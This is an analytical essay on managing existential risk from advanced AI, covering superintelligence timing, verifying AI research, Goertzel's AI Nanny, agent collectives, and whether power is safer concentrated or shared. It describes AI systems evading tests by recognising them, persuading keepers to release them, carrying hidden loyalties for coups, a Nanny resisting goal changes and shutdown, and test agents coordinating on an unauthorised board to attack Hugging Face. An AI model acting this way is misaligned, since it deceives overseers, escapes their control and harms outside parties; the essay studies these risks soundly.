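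The conclusion depends on how much safer AI would become if people waited. Suppose nanotechnology carries a 10% risk of extinction if people face it alone, and no risk once they have a safe superintelligence. Suppose also that superintelligence carries a 20% risk if it comes first.

| Risk from AI if it comes after nanotechnology | Chance of survival, AI first | Chance of survival, nanotechnology first |
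|---|---|---|
| 20% (waiting doesn't help) | 80% | 72% |
| 11% | 80% | 80% |
| 5% | 80% | 86% |

Delay is better only if the extra years improve alignment enough to cut the risk from AI by about half or more. The example also favours haste, because it assumes that a safe superintelligence removes the other danger completely. If it only halved that danger, putting AI first would give a 76% chance of survival, and delay would be better whenever the later risk from AI was below about 16%.

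*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) makes the same objection with rough numbers. Some risks, such as nuclear war and asteroid impacts, build up for as long as the world is exposed to them. Using Toby Ord's estimates, the paper puts these at about 0.003% a year in total. The risk from superintelligence comes all at once, when somebody builds it. The paper's guess is that this risk would have been 50% in 2022 and that each year of alignment research lowers it by about one percentage point. On these figures, delaying superintelligence by a year removes about 300 times as much risk as it adds.

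Engineered pandemics and other future technologies are a better reason to hurry. Ord's estimates of the existential risk from them add up to about 8% this century, close to his 10% for AI. Spread evenly, that is less than 0.1% a year, so these dangers don't justify haste while alignment research is reducing the risk from AI by a percentage point a year.

That rate probably won't last, because researchers tend to solve the easier problems first. Let $r$ be the risk if people launched superintelligence now, $g$ the fraction of that risk which another year of research would remove, and $h$ the yearly risk from everything else. Waiting another year improves the chance of survival roughly when

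$$g\,r>h\,(1-r)$$

Suppose $r$ starts at 50% and research removes 2% of the remaining risk each year, which is one percentage point in the first year and less each year after.

| Yearly risk from everything else | Best time to wait | Risk from AI at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08% | about 127 years | about 4% |
| 1% | about 20 years | about 33% |
| 2% | none | 50% |

Nobody has measured the 2%, so the waiting times are only illustrations. But they show that people who agree about how dangerous AI is can still disagree by a century about when to build it, because they disagree about the other dangers. Waiting also carries a risk that the formula leaves out. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* points out that computer hardware gets cheaper during a delay, so more groups could afford to build a superintelligence, including some too small to employ a safety team.

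Bostrom's recent case for haste rests on a different measure. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise kill the patient. He assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left, and that superintelligence could extend this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If launching it carries a risk $x$ of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

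$$(1-x)\times1400>40$$

This holds for any risk below about 97%. Bostrom acknowledges that the calculation covers only the interests of people alive today. Someone who also cares whether humanity has a future would never accept such odds just to live longer. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls Bostrom's support for speeding up AI abhorrent in present circumstances.

The calculation may still describe how some people will behave. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that accepting a few per cent of AI risk could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors should accept more. Better safety techniques may therefore not always lower existential risk, because a ruler who would have refused to deploy AGI at a 60% risk of dying might deploy it once researchers had reduced the risk to 30%.

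The more practical part of Bostrom's paper is about when to slow down. He expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then study that system directly. Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then wait some months or a few years before full deployment, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This plan requires developers to keep a finished and very dangerous system secure while their rivals catch up. The pauses that companies announced in 2026 have so far lasted weeks, and a company whose rival was six months behind would find it hard to wait two years.

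### Taking advice from AI

Asking a more intelligent system for advice and leaving the decisions to people seems the safest way to use it. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, recommends speeding up the development of systems that forecast new technologies, check facts, verify treaties and find agreements that rivals would accept. For instance, an AI arms inspector could examine a secret laboratory and report only whether it was breaking the rules. This might make inspections acceptable to governments that fear foreign inspectors will steal their secrets. But each government would first have to make sure the inspector had no hidden loyalty to the other side.

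People can check a forecaster by comparing its predictions with what happens. Suppose an AI system assigns a 90% chance to each of 100 separate events, and only 80 happen. The system is almost certainly overconfident, because a well-calibrated one would do that badly less than 1% of the time.

Scoring an AI system's forecasts works much less well for rare disasters. Suppose the system estimates that each of 100 experiments has a 1 in 1,000 chance of releasing a deadly virus, when the true chance is 1 in 100. There is a 37% chance that none of them will release a virus, and the system will then seem to have been right. A good record of forecasting elections and currency crises is some evidence of good judgement, but it doesn't show that the system can judge a danger that has never occurred.

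In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) give an example of advice that people can check. They used several language models together to find 1,943 conclusions in Lex Fridman's podcast interviews and trace the premises behind each one. On existential risk from AI, the optimists and pessimists disagreed mostly about what AI systems will be able to do and what would follow from it, and rarely about present facts. New evidence could therefore, in principle, bring them closer together.

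Two people checked the models' work for a sample of thirty speakers, and anybody can compare a stated premise with the transcript. The models had to infer the unstated premises, which are harder to check, and about three-quarters of the conclusions had at least one. The method also doesn't determine which side is right, which is what a government would most like to know.

AI systems that give people advice can also use it to control them. Bostrom warned in 2003 that a superintelligence confined to a single computer, and able only to exchange text with its keepers, might persuade them to release it. Yann LeCun expects personal AI assistants to protect people from such persuasion, much as spam filters protect them from junk mail. That may work against strangers' systems, but people would then rely on the assistant and have no similar protection against being persuaded by it.

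### Checking an AI system's research

An AI system could instead do the research that makes dangerous technologies safer. Forethought suggests that if AI systems can do alignment research, buying enough computing power might solve a problem that looked impossible to solve in time. Developing a safeguard even a few months sooner could matter if it is then ready before the danger it is meant to prevent. Developers can also start this work on their own, without the nearly universal agreement that a ban on dangerous research needs.

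AI doesn't automatically help defenders more than attackers, however. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, mention a project in which AI found nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux, a widely used operating system, and drafted repairs for them. An attacker could use the same ability to find unrepaired flaws. Genewein and colleagues also estimate that the computing cost of a given AI task falls at least fourfold each year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years, so a careful group could not rely for long on being the only one able to afford it.

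People who use AI for research have to check whether its results are true, which is much harder than scoring a forecaster's predictions. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recommends that companies continue to understand the safety-critical details of how their systems are trained and tested, even after AI agents take over much of the work. It also recommends that they be able to detect agents that misuse computing power, for example by starting an unauthorised training run.

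Yudkowsky and Soares think such measures won't be enough for alignment. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that an AI system that could solve a problem the best human researchers can't solve would already be intelligent enough to be dangerous. Developers also couldn't train a system to be good at alignment, because they don't have a set of correct answers to train it on. And if the system produced a proposal, they would have no way to tell whether it was safe. People who can't solve a problem may, like the alchemists, be unable to recognise a false solution to it.

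The usual reply is that checking a solution is often much easier than finding one. Finding the two prime numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes a while by hand, but anyone can check in a minute that 83 × 97 is correct. If alignment is like this, people can let a far more intelligent system search for solutions and then check them themselves.

Mathematics in 2026 provides the best evidence for this reply. In October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step, so mathematicians don't have to trust the model or even follow its reasoning. OpenAI said the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

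Alignment differs from these problems because nobody can yet write down exactly what has to be proved. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but people still have to check that it is the statement they meant to prove. A proof that an AI system will never delete a file without permission doesn't protect the files if the system can trick someone into giving permission. "This system will not harm humanity" would be a more useful statement to prove, but nobody knows how to express it in terms a computer could check.

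In the interview that Koçak and colleagues analysed, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy goes further, comparing permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that control would require extremely complex software to run without a single error for a hundred years or more while rewriting itself. This is a good argument that control can't be guaranteed, but a safeguard doesn't have to be perfect to be worth having. Reducing the risk from 20% to 1% would be an enormous achievement even if he is right.

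Researchers who can't prove that a system is safe have to rely on tests. In one of Bostrom's 2026 models, a system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe also has a 20% chance of failing each safety test. If it isn't improved between tests, it would pass five in a row 33% of the time. A system with a 10% risk would do so 59% of the time, so five passes are only weak evidence that developers have the safer system. The tests are much better at catching very dangerous systems, since one with an 80% risk would pass all five only about once in 3,000 tries.

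The model also assumes that a dangerous system fails tests by chance. A system that could tell testing from real use might pass every test. Developers might then discover the flaw only in real use, when it was too late to correct it.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on research that can't be graded automatically. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome.

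Two cases can't show how good AI agents are at research in general, and newer models may do better. The study is perhaps more interesting as evidence about checking their work. The judges could more easily see what was wrong with the agents' answers because they had already worked on the same questions, an advantage no one has with the hardest alignment problems.

Other AI systems could do some of the checking. If three checkers each miss one false solution in ten, and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only one in a thousand. But three copies of the same model might all miss the same one in ten. People can test how independent the checkers are by planting known errors, but they learn little this way about errors that no human would think to plant. Checking is therefore likely to work best where people can break a safeguard into small claims and test each one, such as whether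 a vaccine produces antibodies, and worst where the danger appears only when a complete and very capable system is in use.

### AI as a guardian

A guardian would act on its own judgement to prevent disasters. The best-known proposal is the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). Goertzel starts from the familiar premises that relinquishment will fail and that destructive power will spread to smaller and less skilled groups, and adds that people will become less and less able to watch them all. He thinks it would be wrong to freeze technology for good, and that a machine to keep order for a while would be much easier to build than a superintelligence that people could trust with the whole future.

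His AI Nanny would be connected to surveillance systems all over the world and would control a large force of robots. Its designers would give it several fixed goals:

- preventing technologies that threaten its work
- helping to end disease and scarcity
- avoiding actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them
- resisting changes to its goals and rapid increases in its intelligence
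- handing over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years

Goertzel dislikes bosses and admits that part of him rebels against the idea of an AI Nanny. He compares it to government, which he considers unpleasant but necessary. He expects that it would require either one party to install it without asking everyone else, or the great powers to cooperate much more closely than they do today. He answers the objection that power would corrupt it by saying that corruption by power is a fact about human psychology, and that a machine designed to pursue certain goals would have no reason to become greedy. *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (2012) also considers a version that would hold back superintelligence forever.

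People would have to check nearly everything about the Nanny before they switched it on, because afterwards it would control the robots and the surveillance and might treat an attempt to switch it off as a threat to its work. Some of its goals would be especially hard to check. The rule about majorities depends on what people would think if they knew what the Nanny was doing, so when it acted in secret, only the Nanny could judge whether it had kept the rule. It is also supposed to resist changes to its goals while listening to thoughtful people who tell it that it has misunderstood those goals. It would have to distinguish honest corrections from sabotage, and Goertzel concedes that it could get this wrong.

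The weakest part of his case is the claim that the Nanny would be much easier to build than a fully trustworthy superintelligence. He describes its intelligence as mildly superhuman, but also suggests it might be as far above people as people are above apes. According to the Alignment Forum's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that making such a system safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of making a friendly superintelligence. If they are right, the Nanny can't provide time to solve alignment, because people would have to solve most of it first.

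Goertzel's answer depended on how the system was built. He expected programmers to write an advanced AI's goals explicitly, and said that giving it the Nanny's goals might be a more serious problem if its designers had little understanding of how it worked inside. The leading systems of 2026 are closer to that more difficult case, because developers train them on enormous amounts of data and can only partly explain how they reach their decisions.

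Narrower guardians are much easier to check. Forethought describes AI systems that would screen DNA orders to stop anyone from buying the parts of a dangerous virus. Inspectors could send such a system disguised orders every week and count how many it caught. If it did badly, the DNA companies could go back to human reviewers the next day. A screening system wouldn't stop every kind of disaster, which the Nanny is supposed to do, but its failures would be small enough for people to learn from.

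### Collectives of machines

The Nanny is a single system in charge of everything. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) think this picture of a lone superhuman mind is almost certainly wrong. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of connecting minds, such as language, writing and bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts didn't understand their role in the whole economy, so the accounting system was in a sense more intelligent than he was. They expect the next leap to come from billions of people working with even more AI agents, in constantly changing groups.

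They also see a kind of society inside single models. In earlier research with colleagues, they found that the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B work through hard problems in something like a conversation, in which different points of view question and correct one another. Encouraging this made the models more accurate. Models also came to do this more when their training rewarded only correct answers.

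The finding supports the view that argument improves reasoning, but the voices in a debate inside one model have all learned from the same data, so they may share the mistakes that matter most. The historical argument is also limited, because human brains have hardly changed since writing began, and better organisation was almost the only way for people to become more capable. But developers can make a single AI system larger and run it faster, as well as connect it to others.

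*From AGI to ASI* leaves more possibilities open. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence: more computing power, new kinds of AI, large collectives of agents, and AI that improves AI. AI could follow several at once. By their standard, a superintelligence would have to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who had ten years to work on a single problem, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time.

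A collective of AI agents would have advantages that no human organisation has. Developers can copy an agent together with everything it has learned, and agents of the same type can share what they learn almost directly. Genewein and colleagues imagine collectives of nearly identical agents, much like Bostrom's copy clans, and markets in which very different specialists compete. They count a system made of millions of copies as one superintelligence.

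How people could check a collective depends on what kind it is. Evans and colleagues want AI agents to work within institutions, much as people do. A court can function without anyone reading the judge's mind, because the judge, lawyers and jury have defined roles and watch one another. Similarly, a labour department's AI system could audit a company's hiring system for discrimination. They recognise that the auditors need auditing too, and want AI systems in different branches of government to check one another, with people among them. This is more practical than trying to understand every agent, but it works only if the agents stay in their roles and don't help one another break the rules.

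In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 AI agents, which were supposed to work in isolation. According to an August report by METR, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face made it public, OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers.

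An incident during a hacking test shows that agents can form a group their developer never planned, and that testing them one at a time could easily miss this. It is also a reason not to rely on isolation alone to keep an auditor independent of the systems it audits. But a single incident doesn't show how agents would behave as auditors or vaccine researchers.

Human judges are independent of ministers partly because they have different careers and interests, but copies of one model have no such differences. A government that wanted AI systems to check one another would probably have to get them from different developers, record every message between them, and have people re-examine some of the cases in which the systems found nothing wrong.

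## Whether the capability is safer with a few people or with many

Suppose that anyone who controls a greater-than-human capability has a 10% chance of eventually abusing it, and that holders turn abusive independently of one another. With a single holder, the risk is 10%. If there are five holders and it takes a majority of them to do serious harm, at least three have to turn, and the chance of that is

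$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.1^k\,0.9^{5-k}\approx 0.9\%$$

If any one of the five can do the harm alone, the risk is $1-0.9^5$, or about 41%.

| Number of holders | Harm takes a majority | One abuser is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 27% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 41% |
| 25 | about 1 in 6 million | 93% |

Going from one holder to five can therefore cut the risk to less than a tenth or multiply it by four, depending on whether the others can stop an abuser. In most real cases they would sometimes succeed. If they stop each abuser with probability $s$, the risk with $N$ holders is

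$$1-\bigl(1-0.1\,(1-s)\bigr)^N$$

Five holders are then safer than one only if $s$ is above about 79%. With a hundred holders, $s$ has to be about 99%, and with a million, the others can miss only about one abuser in a million.

Real holders are not independent either. Suppose a shared event, such as a war, has a 5% chance of corrupting all five at once, and each holder's overall chance of turning is still 10%. The risk of an abusive majority rises from 0.9% to about 5%. The risk that at least one holder turns falls from 41% to about 28%, because holders more often turn together.

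### The case for few holders

Anyone who could make the virus described at the outset could release it alone, and nobody could call it back. Each extra holder of such a technology adds to the danger, as the comparison of ten laboratories with ten thousand showed. A small group can also keep a secret more easily. If each organisation that holds a dangerous design has a 5% chance of having it stolen each year, the chance of at least one theft within ten years is 40% with one organisation and 92% with five.

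A small group of holders can also decide faster. An epidemic that doubles every three days grows about a hundredfold in 20 days, so a government that acts after a day's discussion faces a far smaller outbreak than an alliance that takes three weeks.

The main attraction of a singleton is that a sole holder has nobody to race against. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, says it can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its territory, such as taxation. He thinks a singleton could end arms races and stop rival groups from using up the resources of space in a rush to colonise it. It could also prevent one state or elite from using a decisive technological lead against everyone else.

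However, a singleton doesn't have to give power to only a few people. Bostrom's examples include a world dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine and a democratic world republic. He also includes a moral code that tells its followers to favour one another, if enough people adopt it that everyone else has a reason to join. All of these can solve global coordination problems. The benefits he describes are therefore a reason to want a single final decision on certain questions, but they don't determine how many people should take part in making it.

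Yudkowsky and Soares come closer to recommending that a few people hold the capability. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they suggest "a crack team of genetically engineered supergeniuses" to help humanity get safely through the transition to superintelligence. The team's job would be technical, but somebody would have to decide what to use an aligned superintelligence for. The people who made that decision, whether the team's members or the leaders of a government it handed the system to, would become the most powerful in history.

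They call worry about a power grab "entirely reasonable", and say the ordinary difficulty of getting people to do what they were hired to do matters much more when the job is to create superintelligence. They still prefer the team to companies growing AI systems that nobody understands, but that is only one of the alternatives. Supervisors of ordinary intelligence might not notice something a member hid in the design, but other enhanced researchers might. Two or three teams would therefore be safer than one if they had to approve one another's work, but probably more dangerous if each could launch a superintelligence alone.

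### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, among others, suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war to stop it from building a bomb. The United States did not use its monopoly to stop other countries, partly out of restraint and partly because it had too few bombs to be sure of winning a war quickly. In 1947 it had only about a dozen.

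The United States offered to give up its monopoly on the atomic bomb in June 1946, when the financier Bernard Baruch presented its plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage the world's uranium mines and every plant able to make material for bombs. It would inspect all other nuclear work and punish violators, and no state could veto the punishment. The United States would destroy its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet government wanted the United States to disarm first and refused to give up its veto. It was also building its own bomb, with help from spies inside the American project.

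Each government asked the other to take the larger risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and factories while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet counterproposal, the United States would have given up its bombs with little means of checking that nobody else was making them. A company or country that led in AI and offered to share control later would face much the same suspicion.

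The monopoly also shows the limits of secrecy. The wartime bomb project employed over 100,000 people at its peak, and one physicist, Klaus Fuchs, told Soviet intelligence a great deal about the design. A sole holder may be a very large organisation with many people who could betray it.

Nuclear weapons have been used in war only at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, when just one country had them. That is some evidence that countries are less likely to use such weapons when a rival could retaliate in kind. But the world was already at war in 1945, so this one case can't show how much difference the monopoly made. Having a rival also creates dangers, such as the false alarm that Petrov had to judge in 1983.

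The United States got its nuclear monopoly partly by accident, since Germany had never come close to a bomb. A country trying to become the sole holder of superintelligence would have to beat rivals who know what is at stake. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, identify three dangers in such an attempt: the rival may win, the race may start a war, and both sides may lose control of the AI.

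The risk of war comes largely from uncertainty. States can count an opponent's missiles but can't easily measure its AI, so two governments might each believe they would win. A government might also fear that its rival's AI will soon be able to find its submarines or stop its missiles, which would give it a reason to strike early. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon doubts even superintelligence could overcome the likely countermeasures, but they reply that the fear alone could make states quicker to shoot in a crisis.

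Some writers say China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, so an American attempt to win the race could be what starts it. For illustration, suppose that a sole holder carries a 10% risk of abuse, but that the race to become one carries a 20% risk of catastrophe. The combined risk is then 28%. People who argue for few holders usually assume that a sole holder already exists, so they leave out the 20% risk from the race.

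### How concentrated control fails

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners who had detained President Gorbachev wanted to storm the Russian parliament building. Special forces officers held back, and the coup collapsed after three days. If an order has to pass through 20 officers and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing, there is a 12% chance that all of them obey.

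In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this protection. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. Somebody inside a company could give a system a secret loyalty that it would keep after the army started using it. Or a small group could have sole access to systems far better than anyone else's at hacking, weapons design and political strategy. If 20 copies of one obedient AI system replaced the 20 officers in the example, they would all refuse or all comply, depending on how the system was trained.

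AI could also help prevent coups. A system that reliably refused to help with one would be harder to bribe or frighten than any officer, and every copy would refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend training systems to do this, checking them for hidden loyalties, and making sure that no single official controls the best ones. This protection works only if someone independent of the leader can check the training, and a leader planning a coup will try to prevent that.

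Concentration can fail even with a well-meaning holder, because fewer outsiders can correct its mistakes. Bostrom lists several ways the rest of the world limits the damage from one badly run state. Richer neighbours may overtake it, its people may emigrate, foreign inventions eventually reach it, and the success of other countries encourages reformers. For example, around three million people left East Germany before its government closed the Berlin border in 1961. A bad singleton would have no other states around it to limit the damage, although Bostrom adds that a good one might deliberately preserve different kinds of society within itself.

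He also thinks a singleton might last forever if surveillance and mind control let it prevent any internal challenge. A permanent tyranny could then be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

Permanence has a less obvious effect on the risk from other dangers. Suppose half of all possible rulers manage dangerous technology well, with a 0.1% yearly risk of catastrophe, and half manage it badly, with a 2% yearly risk.

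| Arrangement | Chance of no catastrophe in a century |
|---|---|
| One ruler, picked at random, for the whole century | 52% |
| A new ruler, picked at random, every 20 years | 38% |
| A review every 20 years that replaces bad rulers and keeps good ones | 69% |

Changing rulers at random is worse than keeping one, because almost every century would then include some bad rulers. Changing rulers helps when people can tell which ones are bad and remove them. A sole holder of the capability with better surveillance and persuasion than anyone else could stop people from doing either, even while sincerely believing that it was a good ruler.

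### What autocrats have done for growth

Economists have used national growth rates to look for the effects of concentrated power. Simply comparing growth under different leaders is misleading, because leaders often lose power when the economy is doing badly. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, therefore studied 57 leaders who died in office of natural causes or accidents, since the timing of such deaths is unrelated to the economy. They compared average growth before and after each death and checked whether the change was unusual for that country.

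Jones and Olken's "Do Leaders Matter?" estimates that a difference of one standard deviation in a leader's quality changes growth by 1.5 percentage points a year, enough to make a country about a third richer after 20 years. Growth changed when autocrats died in office, but not when democratic leaders did. The effect was largest for autocrats without parties or legislatures to contest their rule.

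The method measures how much leaders matter, but not whether autocrats are good or bad for growth. *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?* (Rizio and Skali, 2020) studied this with data on 133 countries from 1858 to 2010. It found no more autocrats with unusually fast growth than luck would produce, but significantly more with unusually slow growth. Countries whose autocrats seemed successful had mostly been growing just as fast before those autocrats took power, while growth fell under the unsuccessful ones.

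Rizio and Skali give the example of Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, from 1965 to 1997. Income per person fell by at least half, while he amassed about $5 billion.

The economists Easterly and Pennings find that non-democratic leaders are no more likely than democratic ones to have a statistically significant effect on growth, which conflicts with Jones and Olken. The kind of autocracy seems to matter. According to the Harris School of Public Policy's *Personalist Penalty*, research by Christopher Blattman and colleagues on 179 countries found slower growth mainly where the ruler held power personally. Autocracies whose parties, legislatures or armies constrained the ruler grew about as fast as democracies. This fits the five-holder example fairly well, since the constrained rulers had people around them who could say no.

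Economic growth is a poor proxy for safety, though. An autocrat might harm the economy but be careful with viruses, or might order a crash programme that makes the country both richer and more dangerous. Most autocrats also took power by force or inherited it from someone who had, so they may be worse than carefully selected people would be.

In another respect, these studies may understate the danger of concentrated power. Even Mobutu needed miners, soldiers and foreign lenders, and he lost power when a rebel army reached his capital. A ruler with greater-than-human AI might need none of them, so the worst rulers could last much longer. The studies therefore give a modest reason to distrust unconstrained rulers, but they don't provide a good estimate of how dangerous one with such AI would be.

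### Superintelligence for everyone

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has made the best-known case for giving the capability to many people. In *Personal Superintelligence* (2025), he proposed giving everyone an AI system that knows them well and helps them pursue their own goals. He contrasted this with the approach of companies that want to direct superintelligence centrally and automate all valuable work. He also said Meta would have to be careful about which models it released for anyone to copy.

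Zuckerberg gave a fuller argument in August 2026, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win cases without deserving to, whereas courts would be fairer than they are now if everyone had one. Similarly, almost no computer would be safe if only one person had a superintelligent hacker, but if everyone had one, people would use them to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. He concludes that safety comes from a balance of power, in which people and institutions check one another.

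Meta would profit from this future. PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* puts the company's quarterly advertising revenue at $59.36 billion, and an assistant that knows each user's goals would be very useful to advertisers, though Zuckerberg promises a private mode that even Meta couldn't look into. The timing was also awkward. Chan and Ortutay (2026) report in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that the essay came out days after a Meta model had hacked another company. These facts don't make his argument wrong, but they are a reason to examine the cases he leaves out closely.

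Setting lawyers against each other works in court because both sides appear before the same judge, and because an unjust verdict harms a limited number of people and can be appealed. Someone can release a lethal virus without first overcoming others who have the same capability. If a million people could make such a virus, the rest would have to stop every one of them who tried to release it, and being able to make one themselves wouldn't help.

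Zuckerberg answers that defenders will have more computing power than attackers, and sometimes better models. For biological weapons, he would control physical materials instead of knowledge and speed up the approval of new treatments. He points out that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done much damage with them. He says society should adjust if harmful examples start to appear.

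Controlling materials is sensible, and would help even if AI made no difference. But waiting for harmful examples relies on trial and error, which works only if the first example does little harm. And if Meta can't see what people ask their assistants in the private mode, it can't notice the one user in a million who is asking how to make a virus, and would have to rely on the model to refuse.

He recognises a danger to the balance. A self-improving AI system, he writes, might get a hundred times as much intelligence from each unit of electricity. Anyone with such a system and slightly more than 1% of the world's computing power could then outweigh everyone else combined. He wants companies to give the significant majority of their computing power to people's own goals. But if 90% served those goals and the other 10% became a hundred times as effective, the 10% would be about eleven times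 as powerful as the rest, unless the improvement spread to everyone almost at once.

Zuckerberg's plan also seems unlikely to create many holders. Three billion people could use Meta's assistants, but Meta would keep control of the models, deciding what they do, how much they cost and when to replace them. Models that people can download and run themselves do spread control, and Meta says it will release some again. But a company can't withdraw such a model if it turns out to be dangerous. Zuckerberg says that he shouldn't be the sole decision-maker, and Meta is giving its independent directors the power to approve safety rules for each release, which constrains him but adds only a handful of holders.

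### Defences and majorities

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes a more careful case for spreading capability. In a 2023 essay he called for "d/acc", or defensive acceleration, which means speeding up technologies that make defence easier than attack, especially ones that don't depend on a central authority, such as clean indoor air, quick vaccines and secure software. This addresses the single-abuser problem, because better defences raise the chance of stopping any abuser.

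Suppose the virus spreads like measles, so that each infected person infects about 15 others if nobody is immune. One case would lead to about 760,000 new cases in the fifth round of infection. If filters and ultraviolet lamps in buildings prevented 80% of infections, each person would infect three others, and the fifth round would have 243 new cases. The epidemic would still grow, but health officials would have much longer to find a vaccine. The filters and lamps would also work without anyone identifying the attacker or reading people's messages.

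Defensive acceleration works only if good defences exist and are in place before an attack. Filters take years to install, and an attacker would choose a weapon they don't stop. A government might have to restrict the virus research in the meantime, so restriction and defensive acceleration are more compatible than their supporters sometimes suggest.

Benson-Tilsen makes a similar case for human intelligence in *HIA and X-risk part 1*. He says societies usually work by having strong moral majorities restrain rule-breakers. If only a small group has access to a powerful technology, rule-breakers may capture it or the group's own morals may drift. If everyone has access, the majority grows stronger along with the rule-breakers and can still restrain them.

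This is convincing for harms that people can see and have time to stop. Enhanced fraudsters would face enhanced auditors, who would probably outnumber them. But a majority restrains most crime by punishing it afterwards, which deters others. The threat of punishment doesn't deter someone who is willing to die in the attack, and punishment is impossible if no court survives. In those cases, even a very large majority would have to find the attacker in time to prevent the attack.

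Benson-Tilsen's argument is stronger as a warning about narrow access. In Gordon and Ragonese's plan, the researchers are psychologically screened before they are enhanced. If the group's values changed afterwards, nobody outside it would be intelligent enough to notice, or perhaps to argue with them.

### Sharing control without spreading it

Several people can share control of a capability without each having a copy. American nuclear missile crews do this on a small scale, since two officers have to turn their keys together. Suppose five people share control of a capability. Each has a 10% chance of turning abusive, and each is honest and well informed enough to approve a necessary action 90% of the time.

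| Approvals needed | Chance that enough holders turn abusive | Chance that a necessary action goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | nearly 100% |
| 2 of 5 | 8% | nearly 100% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 99% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 92% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 59% |

Requiring unanimous approval makes abuse very unlikely, but it blocks two in five necessary actions. Here, a majority rule does well at both preventing abuse and allowing necessary actions. Four or five approvals might be worth the delay for an irreversible action, such as launching a superintelligence, but a single holder's decision should probably be enough to switch one off.

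A shared lock can work only while access to the capability can still be restricted. That is possible for a warhead, or for an AI system that runs only in guarded data centres, but not for a recipe that fits on a sheet of paper or a model that people have already downloaded. Holders who want to share control therefore have to agree before the capability spreads.

In 2025 Buterin suggested a lock that would let industrial AI chips keep running only if three international bodies each signed an approval every week. The signatures would cover all such chips or none, so no government could use the system to switch off only its rivals' chips. But any one of the three bodies could stop all the locked chips by refusing to sign, and a country that made its own chips could leave out the lock.

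Rivals who won't share one system can still inspect one another. Suppose five holders each have their own capability and a 10% chance of abusing it, and each of the other four has an independent 40% chance of noticing an abuser's plans in time. At least one of them will then notice 87% of the time. If noticing is enough to stop the abuser, the total risk is about 6%, compared with 10% for a single holder. If each has only a 20% chance of noticing, the total risk is about 19%, and a single holder would be safer.

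Argentina and Brazil have inspected each other's nuclear plants through a joint agency since 1991. Both had secretly developed ways to enrich uranium, and each feared that the other wanted a bomb. Neither country has built one. However, they faced no serious threat of war, and both had recently replaced military governments with civilian ones that wanted better relations.

The United States and Russia also inspected each other's nuclear forces under the New START treaty. The visits stopped during the pandemic in 2020, and Russia suspended its part in the treaty in 2023, after invading Ukraine. Mutual inspection can fail just when distrust between the holders makes it most necessary.

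The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, the American report that preceded Baruch's plan, included precautions for such a failure. It divided nuclear work by how dangerous it was. Countries could run small research reactors and make medical isotopes themselves, while the international authority would run the mines and enrichment plants. The authority would also place its plants in many different countries. If a government seized the plants on its territory, everyone would know, and it would gain little lead because its rivals would have plants on their own territory.

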